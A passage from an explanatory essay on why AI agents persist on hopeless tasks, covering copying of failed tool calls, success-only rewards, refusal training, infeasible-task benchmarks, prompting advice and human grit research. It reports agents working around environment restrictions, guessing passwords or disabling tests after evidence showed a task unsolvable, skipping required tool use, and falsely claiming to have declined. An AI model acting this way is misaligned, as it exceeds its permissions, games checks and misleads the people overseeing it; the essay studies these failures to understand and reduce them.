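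Xiao and Yu detected no difference, in any of ten models, between how often agents switched away from their own work and from someone else's. For eight of the models, the data ruled out a gap of more than five points in either direction. The largest estimate was for Qwen3-Next, which switched 8 points less often when the work was someone else's. That is the opposite of what self-justification predicts, though it could be chance. An agent held back by the content of its transcript should switch equally often in both cases, since the content is the same whoever produced it.

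The test is less decisive for some models than the count of ten suggests. For Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated difference was zero with a margin of 1.9 points, about what 200 pairs of runs would produce if nearly every run switched under both descriptions. If so, these models showed almost no persistence that ownership could increase. The ownership label was also mild, as in the investment stories.

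In a further experiment, Xiao and Yu let agents get into the dead end by themselves, rigging the first five searches to favour the false trail and then letting the search tool work normally. The large effect on Qwen3-Next did not reappear, since 24 of the 25 runs that reached a normal search switched. But the other 175 runs ended earlier, so the 25 may be unusual. Among the other models' runs that reached a normal search, Haiku 4.5 switched in 49 percent, MiniMax M2.5 in 99 percent, and the remaining seven in 78 to 86 percent.

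Several of these rates are lower than those after a fabricated history, but the agents had already used part of their budget, and the experiment had no neutral version for comparison. It therefore gives only weak evidence that an agent's own dead end holds it back, and little evidence about pride in one's own work.

### Copying a failed call

If the content of a transcript doesn't matter as a record of investment, it may matter so much partly because language models tend to copy text in front of them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this tendency in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

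The models worked in a simulated office with twelve tools for managing files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan introduced a typical mistake into a correct tool call, such as leaving out a required argument or misspelling the tool's name, then compared how likely the model was to write that faulty call before and after the transcript recorded the call and its error message. Among four candidate calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always took the most likely next token, they never wrote the faulty call beforehand but reproduced it exactly in 19 percent of cases afterwards.

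The record contains the wording of the call and the news that it failed. To separate the two, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been received. This gives

change in log-probability = effect of the call's wording + effect of the error message

In the smallest model, the log-probability of the failed call rose by 23.9, of which 21.7 came from the wording and 2.2 from the error message. Overall, the wording accounted for 83 percent of the effect. In the office tasks, the error message made the failed call slightly more likely, perhaps because it repeated the name of the tool and the argument. In a second set of tasks, repairing short Python programs, the error message made the models less likely to repeat the faulty program, but the wording had an opposite effect that was typically about 60 times stronger.

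Agents probably repeat failed commands because language models tend to copy patterns from earlier text. To predict the next token, a model looks for earlier places where the same tokens occurred and favours whatever came next there. Researchers call the parts of the network that do this "induction heads". Copying is useful in ordinary text, where a surname should be spelled the same way on page ten as on page one. In an agent's transcript, it can lead the model to repeat a mistake. If a command to save a file has failed and the model begins another, the opening tokens match the failed command, and the model favours the rest of it. In one of Gumaan's runs, a model wrote the same faulty command five times in a row. Gumaan measured probabilities and did not look inside the networks, so the role of induction heads is an inference from other work.

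Copying also makes the correct call more likely, because that call usually shares most of its tokens with the failed one. But the correct call gained only 4.3 units of log-probability on average, while the failed call gained 17.4.

From the outside, this looks like a sunk-cost effect. The pull grows with repetition. A second failure of the same call added another 3.3 units, and a third brought the increase to 4.0. In the extended stopping rule, the weight on past spending also makes quitting harder as failures mount. The two explanations predict different results when the transcript records that an attempt failed but not what it was. The agent has spent just as much, so a sunk-cost motive should be as strong as before. Gumaan tested this with a bare note that the attempt had failed, and most of the pull disappeared.

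### Which change to the record works

In Gumaan's measurements, telling an agent not to repeat a failed call left the probability of repeating it almost unchanged (an increase of 0.07 units, with a confidence interval that included zero). The failed call stays in the record after the instruction is added, and its presence there drives the copying. Earlier research also found that naming something can make a model more likely to produce it, even when the instruction is to avoid it.

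Gumaan then let a model with half a billion parameters work freely on 24 office tasks, with six different ways of handling its failures:

| What the harness did after a failure | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Kept both and added "do not repeat" | 24% | 17% | 58% |
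| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Kept both but blocked the exact wording | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Used the description and the block together | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

The description named the tool and the type of error, such as a badly formatted argument, but left out the call itself. The harness can write this description from information it already has, without calling the model again. In the earlier probability measurements, this change removed 76 percent of the increase and almost eliminated exact repeats. In the free runs it roughly halved exact repeats, although with 24 tasks the difference could be chance. Blocking the exact wording had a clearer effect, but in one run the blocked model kept the same faulty command and began adding pieces of the error message to it.

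None of these changes to the record made the agent better at its job. The "do not repeat" instruction did raise the success rate by 17 points, but without clearly reducing repetition, and Gumaan doesn't explain why. A model this small also has other problems, such as writing ordinary prose when the harness needed a tool call, which it did in 18 percent of its actions.

Deleting the failed attempt was the worst option by a wide margin. Deletion restored the exact input that had led to the mistake, and the model repeated the mistake because it always took the most likely next token. A person who throws away their notes still remembers that the idea failed, but a stateless model has no record of the failure outside its input. Gumaan concludes that the input has to change after a failure, but that the failed call should not be the change.

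### Does a fresh start help?

In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) recommends clearing the failed attempt from an agent's context before every retry. Yang cites a coding agent that solved 76.1 percent of a set of software problems on the first try and 81.2 percent within three. If each retry had been as likely to succeed as the first try, three tries would have solved 98.6 percent. Yang attributes the shortfall to failed attempts left in the context.

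But the problems that remain after a first failure are the harder ones, so later tries should succeed less often anyway. Yang's figures include an agent that started every retry afresh, and its shortfall was even larger. It should have solved 86.7 percent of problems within five tries but solved only 49.5 percent. Leftover text cannot explain that gap, so it probably does not explain all of the shortfall when the record is kept.

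*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides better support for clearing the record. The researchers found that as a run gets longer, models pay more attention to their own earlier replies, especially to the matching position in each reply, as if the replies were examples to imitate. They then had the harness cut the history back to the most recent exchange whenever it reached twelve exchanges. Compared with keeping the full history, this raised the average score over eight kinds of task from 54.4 to 68.9 for Qwen3-8B, from 48.3 to 59.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 64.6 to 71.1 for GPT-4o mini.

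This contradicts Gumaan's result less than it seems to. Wan and colleagues let the models choose with some randomness among likely tokens, so a shortened history did not force the same action again. They also kept the latest exchange. A fresh start can therefore free an agent from its habits if something makes the next attempt different, but the agent may still fail. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), restarting agents with a fresh context changed how they failed, but at most one attempt in 20 succeeded with or without a restart.

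Changes in what an agent observes can also keep it from repeating itself. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes a model trying to open a mechanical puzzle box. When a joint didn't move, the scene stayed the same, and the model often repeated the same short sequence of moves until its budget ran out. These loops were less common in runs with noisier perception. The noise may have helped by making each observation of the box slightly different, though a correlation can't establish that.

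### Larger models and their own mistakes

Gumaan's models are tiny by current standards, and the effect shrank with size within each family of models. On a line fitted to the six results, the effect reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate, because it ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out.

The results for small models also seem to conflict. Recording the failed call made a repeat far more likely in the probability measurements, yet in the free runs the model repeated itself much less with the record (31 percent) than without it (80 percent). *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) offers a way to reconcile them. It tested eight models, again with at most 1.7 billion parameters, on three games, including Connect Four. After a failed move went into the transcript, its new probability hardly depended on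 its old one. A move that had started a full unit of log-probability above another ended only 0.18 above it. Recording the failure therefore raised the probability of moves the model would not have chosen and lowered the probability of moves it was about to choose.

In the office measurements, Gumaan wrote the faulty calls himself, so the rise from 0.06 to 0.54 applies to mistakes the models were unlikely to make. A working agent's mistakes are mostly moves that looked likely to it. The record helps somewhat with those, but the models still repeated 38 percent of the failed moves they had been about to choose. The pattern also varied between models, and Llama 3.2 1B on average became less likely to repeat a failed move.

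Gumaan also followed one model, OLMo 2 1B, through its training. The pull towards failed moves was already there when the model had learned only to predict text, and later training on preferred and rejected answers removed most of it. Because the pull appeared so early, it seems more like a tendency to copy than anything like pride.

Gumaan could not run a planned check at 7 billion parameters. The nearest test on larger models is in *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which studies a slightly different fault. The agent repeats a call that worked, gets the same result back and learns nothing. At 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs, Chen and colleagues either kept or deleted the record of the model's latest call. The model repeated that call in 3.3 percent of samples with the record and 48.8 percent without it. For a model of this size, then, the record of its recent action mainly protects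 against repeating it.

The protection weakens as the transcript grows. At 150 points where the agent had gone on to loop, it repeated the call in 4.9 percent of samples when it chose right after the call ran, but in 16.5 percent when it chose later with the full record still in place. Over whole runs with the complete history, Qwen3-8B made at least one useless repeat call in 29 percent of tasks, the larger Qwen3-32B in 26 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21 percent. Replacing older parts of the history with summaries raised the figure for Qwen3-8B to 57 percent.

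The failures that Gumaan studied also occur in bigger models. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B kept repeating the same invalid action on websites, where people, according to the paper, tend to revise their plans. Models also copy themselves more loosely in ordinary chats. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied four models, including GPT-5.2, and found that later answers were often just as good when each earlier reply was replaced with a one-sentence summary. In one example, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from its first answer that did not belong in the second. A person might make that mistake by editing old code, but the model made it while writing a new answer.

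Chen and colleagues found that blocking repeated calls did little to stop the agent from proposing them. When the harness refused to run repeats, Qwen3-8B still proposed one in 71 percent of tasks, compared with 70 percent before. They then trained the model on pairs from its own runs, teaching it to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop over the one that had continued it. The share of tasks with useless repeats fell from 57 to 6 percent, and the average run fell from 15 steps to fewer than 5, with about the same success rate. Part of the change was that the model stopped more readily. At points where the untrained model had looped, the trained model submitted a final answer 24 percent of the time, up from 3.6 percent.

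## How rewards, time limits and task selection shape persistence

Chen and colleagues trained a model to quit sooner using pairs of its own actions, where one action in each pair had broken a loop. A common form of reinforcement learning uses much less information, scoring an attempt only by whether it succeeded and ignoring how long it took and how it ended. This can make a model persistent without any desire to finish.

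### How scoring only success favours carrying on

*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents for long tasks, scores each attempt at fixing a bug 1 if the repaired program passes all the required tests and 0 if it doesn't. The training procedure then compares attempts at the same task with one another.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to fix one bug and three succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 3/16, or about 0.19. Each success is therefore about 0.81 above the average and each failure about 0.19 below it. Training adjusts the weights to make every action in the three successful attempts more likely and every action in the 13 failed attempts slightly less likely.

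Suppose that in two of the three successful runs, the agent's first repair failed and it wrote another. Because those runs scored 1, training makes the agent more likely to try again after a failure. Among the 13 failed runs, the agent stopped after ten steps in one and said honestly that it could not find the bug, while in another it tried things at random for 200 steps. Both runs scored 0, so the agent gets no credit for being honest or for saving 190 steps. Over thousands of tasks, the agent is sometimes rewarded for trying again but never for stopping.

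The agent receives no reward after training. When it works for a user, it has only the habits it learned from earlier scores, which are stored in its weights, and it learned them when extra steps carried no penalty.

*Arctic-SWE* gives −1 to a run that ends in malformed tool calls, because a score of 0 would make malformed calls no worse than trying and failing. A run that reaches its limit unfinished gets 0, the same as a run in which the agent tried, failed and said so.

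A success-only score also gives no information about what to do along the way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a search agent whose only reward was for a correct final answer. The agent improved until about training step 2,000, then stalled while still performing worse than a smaller published agent. The paper attributes the stall to the reward, which couldn't teach the model when to search again or when it had enough evidence, so training only reinforced the habits it already had. A stall can have other causes, but if this explanation is right, a model that rarely quits before training will have few examples of quitting to learn from.

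### What an honest stop is worth

Training favours carrying on when

P(success) − price of the remaining steps > reward for an honest stop

where success is worth 1. The stopping rule weighed only the next try, while this comparison covers all the tries that remain.

Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of finishing its task, success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and extra steps carry no penalty. The expected reward for carrying on is then 0.1. If an honest stop earns 0, training favours carrying on, and it would do so even if the chance of success were one in a million. If an honest stop earns 0.2, stopping is the better choice. The agent should then quit whenever its chance of success is below 20 percent, including on tasks it would have solved 15 times out of 100.

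A penalty for each step can have the same effect without any reward for stopping. If the agent needs 100 more steps and loses 0.002 on each, continuing is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so stopping with a reward of zero is better.

As with the stopping rule, the agent doesn't have to do this sum. The comparison describes which habit earns more across many training runs.

The comparison also assumes that the agent must choose between stopping now and carrying on to the end. If it can stop later, it can use all its unpenalized tries first and claim the 0.2 just before the limit, which is never worse than stopping now. A reward for honest stopping should therefore teach an agent to admit failure, but the agent won't learn to do so early unless delay lowers its reward.

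Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (*Knowing When to Quit*, 2026) analysed the version with no penalty per step for models that write out long chains of reasoning. At each point in the text, their rule estimates the chance that the final answer will be right and stops the model when that chance falls below a fixed reward for giving up. They prove that, with perfect estimates, this rule does at least as well on average as always continuing. A rule that waits longer before stopping can still do better if runs that looked poor tend to recover.

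In practice, a small probe on the model's internal activity estimated this chance. Phi-3 solved 16 percent of a set of olympiad problems. When the rule withheld 90 percent of its answers, 64 percent of the remaining ones were correct, compared with 34 percent for simpler methods. So the network contained enough information to stop sensibly, but the decision to stop came from the added rule.

### Discounts and charges for steps

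Developers can discourage delay by discounting, which means multiplying a reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step before it arrives. At 0.999 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37% of its full value.

| Steps until the reward | Value of certain success | Value of a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.037 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

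If stopping earns nothing, discounting never makes it the better choice, because even an expected reward of 0.0007 is more than 0. But if stopping earns 0.05, an agent with a 10 percent chance of success should continue when success is 100 steps away and stop when it is 5,000 steps away. Working through all 5,000 steps and claiming the 0.05 only after failing would be worth about 0.001 in total, because the delay reduces the value of the 0.05 too.

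Discounting also makes shortcuts more attractive. An honest method with a 90 percent chance of success after 1,000 steps is worth 0.33, while a shortcut with a 40 percent chance of fooling the tests immediately is worth 0.40.

Human impatience can change during a day. In a study by Wiehler and colleagues, participants became less willing to wait for money after hours of hard mental work. An agent's discount rate is a constant that a developer sets before training, so it does not change when the agent finishes something difficult.

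A penalty for extra steps can also fail to apply to the runs it should shorten. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains tool-using agents and gives the full reward for a task completed in 12 steps or fewer. Each further step reduces the reward by 0.02, down to a floor of 0.3 at 47 steps. An unfinished task earns up to 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent got right, regardless of the run's length.

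The length penalty therefore applies only to successes. An agent 60 steps into a hopeless task loses no reward by taking another step, unless it repeats itself, since four identical calls reduce the reward to zero. This design encourages agents to succeed quickly but not to leave hopeless tasks early. The paper acknowledges that the reward includes nothing for correctly giving up. It relies instead on separate constraints and on practice with cases where every route fails.

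### Training horizons

The training horizon is the most steps an agent was allowed in a single attempt during training. It limits how long the agent could keep failing and still earn a reward.

Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of solving a task on each try and never quits. If the time limit allows five tries, it succeeds 23 percent of the time, and every successful run has at most four failures. If the limit allows 50 tries, it succeeds 92 percent of the time, and about three quarters of the successful runs have at least five failures. Training makes the actions in successful runs more likely, including the tenth or thirtieth try in the longer ones.

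A step limit can also discourage persistence. A run that would have succeeded one step after the limit scores 0, so an agent that can tell the limit is close may learn to submit whatever it has. A model trained on runs of at most 200 steps has never practised step 2,000, so its behaviour there depends on how habits from shorter runs carry over.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained for long-running tasks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction in their environment, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways around the restriction. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and later restored limited access with closer monitoring. The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this ability directly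 kept a model's behaviour acceptable for longer.

We would expect this if longer horizons produce more persistence, but OpenAI does not compare models that differ only in horizon. The new model was probably also more capable, and an agent that is more likely to succeed on each try has good reason to keep trying.

### Leaving out tasks that nobody can solve

If a task is impossible, all 16 attempts score 0, so none is better or worse than the average and the procedure leaves the weights unchanged. *Bench2Robust* reports that without partial credit, 38 percent of its training tasks produced no differences in reward, though the agent may have always solved some of these. Developers pay for every run, so they have a reason to remove impossible tasks.

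Removing unsolvable tasks from training changes little under a success-only score, because the model learns nothing from them. It matters when the developer would otherwise have rewarded agents for recognising that a task was unsolvable. A model trained only on solvable tasks gets no examples where stopping is correct. This is the s = 1 case of the stopping rule, in which failures never justify quitting.

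Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this with four small models and about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. In some cases, reinforcement learning on the ordinary problems cut the rate at which the models declined to answer unanswerable questions by more than 80 percent.

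The researchers then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for instance by deleting a necessary number. On these, "I don't know" scored 1 and any other answer scored 0. After ordinary training, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 1 percent of a separate set of unanswerable word problems. After training with the mixture, it declined 81 percent. It also declined 94 percent of unanswerable factual questions, up from 1 percent, although all its training problems were mathematical. The smallest model barely changed, from 0 to 4 percent on the word problems.

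The comparison above suggests why making 10 percent of problems unanswerable can be enough. If a problem gives no clue whether it is answerable, "I don't know" earns 0.1 on average, while attempting an answer earns 0.9 times the model's chance of solving it. Declining is better when that chance is below about 11 percent, so the mixture works like a small reward for stopping honestly on every hard problem.

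It also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, from 55 to 47 percent on one set of competition problems and from 90 to 88 percent on easier school problems. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the altered problems by hand and found that about 13 percent were not properly unanswerable.

This experiment shows that training can remove or restore a model's readiness to decline. But the models answered a question in a single reply and did not have to work through repeated setbacks with tools, so applying these results to a coding agent that won't quit is an inference.

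### When paying for refusals fails

A developer can also reward refusals without changing the tasks. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Knowing When to Quit*, which shares its main title with a separate paper by Davidov and colleagues. They used the Countdown puzzle, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They trained several versions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and varied only how they treated refusals. A correct answer always scored 1 and a wrong one −1.

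| Treatment of refusals in training | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.7% | 13.9% | 26.4% |
| Refusal scores −1 | 64.1% | 0.3% | 35.6% |
| Refusal scores 0 | 62.7% | 0.5% | 36.8% |
| Refusal scores 0.5 | 63.4% | 0.6% | 36.0% |
| Refusal scores 0, with added examples of refusals | 61.0% | 37.2% | 1.8% |

When a refusal scored the same as a wrong answer, refusals almost disappeared. Correct answers rose by 4.4 percentage points and wrong answers by 9.2. This increased the total reward, because each extra correct answer scored 2 points more than a refusal and each extra wrong answer scored the same as one. A user who has to check every answer might not consider this an improvement.

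Raising the score for a refusal hardly helped, and the model still refused fewer than one puzzle in a hundred. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, an attempt with a chance p of being right is worth 2p − 1 on average. The model should therefore refuse whenever p is below 0.5 if a refusal scores 0, and whenever p is below 0.75 if a refusal scores 0.5.

Guan and colleagues explain that the model almost never refused during training, so the procedure had almost no refusals to reinforce. They created examples by editing the model's failures. They kept the reasoning, replaced the false answer with an apology and a short account of the progress made, and scored the edited version 0 instead of the original's −1. With these examples, the model refused 37 percent of the time and kept its accuracy.

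Their explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The untrained model refused about 14 percent of the evaluation puzzles, so some refusals should have come up during training. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, started with a lower refusal rate (7.9 percent), yet scoring refusals 0 was enough to raise it to 24.6 percent.

The loss of refusals also seems to have been fairly specific to the task. On Sudoku, which wasn't in the training, the 8-billion-parameter model that had stopped refusing Countdown puzzles refused slightly more often than before (13.1 percent, up from 10.6). The refusals of the version trained on added refusals did transfer to Sudoku, where it refused 36.6 percent of puzzles with almost no loss of accuracy.

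Training may also shift the balance between persisting and stopping without making a model better at judging when to do each. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) trained versions of a model to choose between asking another question and stopping. Every version traded persistence on unfinished tasks against stopping on finished ones, and versions trained on only one kind of comparison ended up at opposite extremes.

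### Agents on tasks that cannot be done

If current training gives agents little reason to stop, they should do badly on impossible tasks. Several benchmarks find that they do, but none varied the training.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built 1,036 infeasible tasks from solvable ones. They had three strong models complete the original tasks, noted which tools every successful run had used, and removed those tools. Two people checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that about 95 percent were infeasible. The researchers then told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting and to stop if it wasn't.

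The best model, GPT-5.5, wrongly continued in 23.5 percent of cases, averaged over the four task sources. The worst, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B, did so in 73.9 percent. Runs that continued used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped.

Much of this may not be persistence as defined here, because the agents made the judgement before meeting any setback. The paper also lists how many infeasible tasks each model "correctly completed", and those totals exactly match the number of wrong continuations (223 for GPT-5.5 and 678 for Qwen3.5-9B). If the label is right, every wrong continuation produced a correct answer, which makes it hard to call them mistakes. More likely, the table counts continuations. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 of these cases and found that in 91 the model had answered directly without using the required tools, perhaps from memory, which is closer to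 skipping the work than to persisting.

Cheng and colleagues' results on model size fit better with an influence from training. Among the Qwen3.5 models, wrong continuations fell unevenly from 73.9 percent at the smallest size to 44.7 percent at the largest. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, they rose from the 70-billion-parameter model to the 405-billion-parameter model. The researchers infer that each developer's training choices matter more than size, which is reasonable, but they did not examine the training itself.

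Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested agents on pairs of tasks that were identical except for one change that made acting wrong, such as contradictory instructions or a tool that failed. An agent passed a pair only if it acted on the sound version and explicitly declined the altered one, so always acting or always refusing would score zero. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs. On average, the models were right on 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1 percent of those they should have declined.

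The benchmark's scoring makes agents look more persistent than they were. It counts a run as a failure if the agent avoids the wrong action but never says it is declining, which happened in 17.8 percent of runs on altered tasks. The agent took the wrong action without saying it was declining in only 19.7 percent of these runs. In another 2.6 percent, it took the wrong action and then claimed to have refused, which is worse for the user than an honest mistake.

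Models' success at doing tasks did little to predict their success at declining them. Across recent generations, Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at declining tasks, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at doing tasks and worse at declining them. This is some evidence that persistence doesn't inevitably come with ability, and that developers can change it.

### Carrying on after the evidence is in

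*Knowing When to Stop* comes closest to studying persistence in the sense used here. The researchers took 102 solvable software repairs and introduced faults into the environment, such as a folder that the agent couldn't edit. For each fault, they specified which observations would show that it couldn't be solved without outside help. They collected 19,371 runs from eight models.

When a fault required outside help, the agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6 percent of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34 percent of runs reached the 80-step limit. All the unsafe requests the researchers detected, such as guessing passwords or disabling tests, came after the agent had the evidence.

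The paper attributes this to training for completion. The mechanism described above would produce such behaviour, but the study didn't train any models, so the attribution is an inference. If all eight models had training that rewarded completion, which seems likely, that training alone does not make an agent use up its budget. Neither GPT-5.6 model ever reached the limit, and the two Qwen3-Coder models did so in fewer than 1 percent of runs.

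Training did not make the behaviour permanent either. The researchers gave the agents a tool for handing a problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34 to 6.7 percent, and the share with an unsafe request after the evidence was in fell from 3.9 to 0.7 percent. The weights were the same in both conditions, and the agents could already end a run honestly by marking the work as unverified, so the change must have come from the tool and its instructions. Prompts can also increase persistence.

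The tool also caused some agents to give up too soon. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over a problem that would have gone away after two failed calls. All ten runs failed.

To test the inference about training, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same repair tasks, including some with faults that no agent can fix. On those tasks, one copy would score 0 for stopping honestly and the other would score 1. If training for completion causes the extra 38.9 calls, the copy rewarded for honest stops should make far fewer of them on a kind of fault absent from its training. If both copies carried on equally long, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps habits learned from human writing.

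Persistence may lead to misconduct as well as wasted computing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents rarely gave up on a security evaluation of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. It also reports that misconduct could become more likely with harder tasks and more reasoning. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

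Those graders will have to distinguish broken tasks from hard ones. A grader that rewards every plausible claim that a task is broken would have the same effect as the stop reward of 0.2, and agents would learn to give up on problems they could sometimes have solved.

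## Prompts and harnesses compared with human grit

*Knowing When to Stop* showed that a new tool and a few instructions can shorten an agent's hopeless runs without further training. The grit that psychologists study is less changeable, a trait that people carry from one task to the next over many years.

### What the Grit Scale measures

Duckworth, Peterson and colleagues (2007), in *Grit*, defined the trait as "perseverance and passion for long-term goals". They tested how well it predicted adults' level of education, Ivy League undergraduates' grades, whether cadets stayed at West Point, the US military academy, and rankings in the National Spelling Bee. On average, grit accounted for 4 percent of the variation in these outcomes, a correlation of about 0.2. Grittier people did not have higher IQs, but they tended to be much more conscientious (careful, organised and hard-working). Grit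 still explained a little of the variation in outcomes that IQ and conscientiousness did not.

Duckworth's *12-Item Grit Scale* asks people how well 12 statements describe them. Six are about effort, such as "Setbacks don't discourage me". The other six are about changing interests, such as "My interests change from year to year", and agreeing with them lowers the score. The score is the average of all 12 items, from 1 to 5. Someone who works extremely hard but takes up a new field every year could get 5 on every effort item and 1 on every interest item, for an average of 3, the same score as someone who answers "somewhat like me" to everything.

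The two halves of grit probably do not belong in one score. *Much Ado about Grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) combined 584 results from 88 samples, covering 66,807 people, and could not confirm that the halves form a single trait. Grit correlated only moderately with performance and with staying in a programme, and very strongly with conscientiousness. Iowa State University (2016) quoted Credé as calling grit "really just a repackaging or relabeling of conscientiousness". That slightly understates the value of the effort half, which predicted academic performance even after the analysis accounted for conscientiousness.

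The best-known claim for grit also rests on a mistake. Duckworth and a colleague wrote in 2009 that cadets who scored well above average on grit were 99 percent more likely to complete summer training at West Point. Credé and colleagues point out that this figure is an increase in odds, not probability. About 94 percent of all cadets finished. If the completion rate rises from 95 to 97.5 percent, the odds of finishing roughly double, from 19 to 1 to 39 to 1, but a cadet is only 2.6 percent more likely to finish.

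Credé and colleagues also suggest that grit could be a handicap on unfamiliar, poorly defined problems, where people have to abandon methods that don't work, and that very gritty people may be slow to ask for help. They cite Albert Einstein, who spent years on an approach to general relativity that contained a mathematical error and overcame some of the obstacles only after consulting mathematicians. AI agents have a similar problem when they keep working after the evidence shows that they need human help.

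The half of the grit scale that measures consistency of interests doesn't obviously apply to agents, because the user chooses the goal and so an agent has no interests that could change from year to year. The half that measures effort does apply, at least as a description of behaviour.

### Grit as a way of responding to evidence

In *Grit*, the philosophers Morton and Paul (2019) give an account that is easier to compare with the stopping rule. They argue that people often quit because setbacks convince them they will fail, not because the work is painful. A doctoral student whose papers keep getting rejected may value scholarship as much as ever but leave because she no longer expects to succeed. On this view, grit partly means staying confident despite discouraging evidence.

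Morton and Paul argue that grit need not involve self-deception. Evidence about distant goals is usually inconclusive, so two rational people can disagree about how strong it must be before they change their minds. Morton and Paul call this required strength the evidential threshold. Committing to a goal should raise a person's threshold, because someone who switched whenever an alternative looked more promising could rarely finish anything difficult.

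The threshold can be added to the stopping rule. With the usual figures (V = 100, λ = 0.2, even odds that the task is solvable and a cost of 5 per try), each failure is 1.25 times as likely if the task is unsolvable. Someone who revises their belief after every failure quits after five, when the evidence favours "unsolvable" by about 3 to 1. A grittier person might keep the original belief until the evidence reaches 10 to 1, at the eleventh failure. Their belief that the task is solvable then drops from 0.5 to about 0.08, and they quit too.

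On Morton and Paul's account, a gritty person still responds to evidence, but later. They reject the idea that commitment means refusing to reconsider, and they accept that some gritty people are deluded and should stop. They think the best threshold for responding to evidence depends on circumstances, and that people in poverty or facing severe discrimination may do better if they respond to bad news sooner.

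*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022), a reply to Morton and Paul's paper, objects that they overlook the role of freedom and have trouble coordinating a person's reasoning before a commitment with their reasoning after it. The student's case shows why this might be a problem. She might have counted a discouraging statistic as a good reason not to enroll, but once enrolled, she needs more evidence to be moved, so the same statistic may not be enough to make her quit. Morton and Paul would say that her situation has changed because she now has a commitment to protect.

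An agent usually gets its equivalent of a commitment from someone else, in the form of an instruction.

### "Keep going"

In 2025, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* advised developers to tell the model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved", because it might otherwise hand control back to the user too early. The guide also recommended reminding the model to use tools instead of guessing and, optionally, to plan before each step. Together, the three reminders raised GPT-4.1's score on OpenAI's internal version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by close to 20 percent. OpenAI gave no separate figure for the persistence reminder, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

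The guide attributes the effect to training that made GPT-4.1 follow instructions closely and literally. If so, the model kept going because it was told to, much as it would answer in French if asked, and in a person that would be closer to obedience than to grit.

In its sample prompt for fixing bugs, OpenAI also told the model that the problem could "definitely be solved without the internet". This is again the s = 1 case of the stopping rule, but here the certainty comes from a sentence in the prompt.

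OpenAI's later guides changed the advice several times. The *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) said the model sometimes stopped before finishing long tasks, called this "promptable", and supplied longer instructions on persisting. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warned against carrying over old instructions and recommended explicit stopping conditions, such as answering once there is enough evidence. *Using GPT-6.2*, the current guide, again asks the model to "persist until you've completed the task", but also tells it to check that it has authorisation and to stop if it is blocked, if the user has to make a decision, or before doing anything irreversible.

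Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* has a sample prompt telling Claude to be "as persistent and autonomous as possible" when the harness will compact its transcript, because Claude might otherwise wrap up its work as it nears its context limit. Another prompt in the guide makes Claude more hesitant, so that it changes files only when the user clearly asks it to. A developer can use either prompt with the same model weights.

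Prompts may matter less for newer models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80 percent of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newer models, with no measurable loss on coding evaluations. Training may have replaced some of those instructions, though coding evaluations do not measure persistence directly.

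### A harness that calls the model again

Developers can also keep a run going after the model has stopped. When the model writes its final message, a re-prompting harness adds another message to the transcript, such as an instruction to continue, and calls the model again. This is like a manager sending back every unfinished report with a note saying "finish it".

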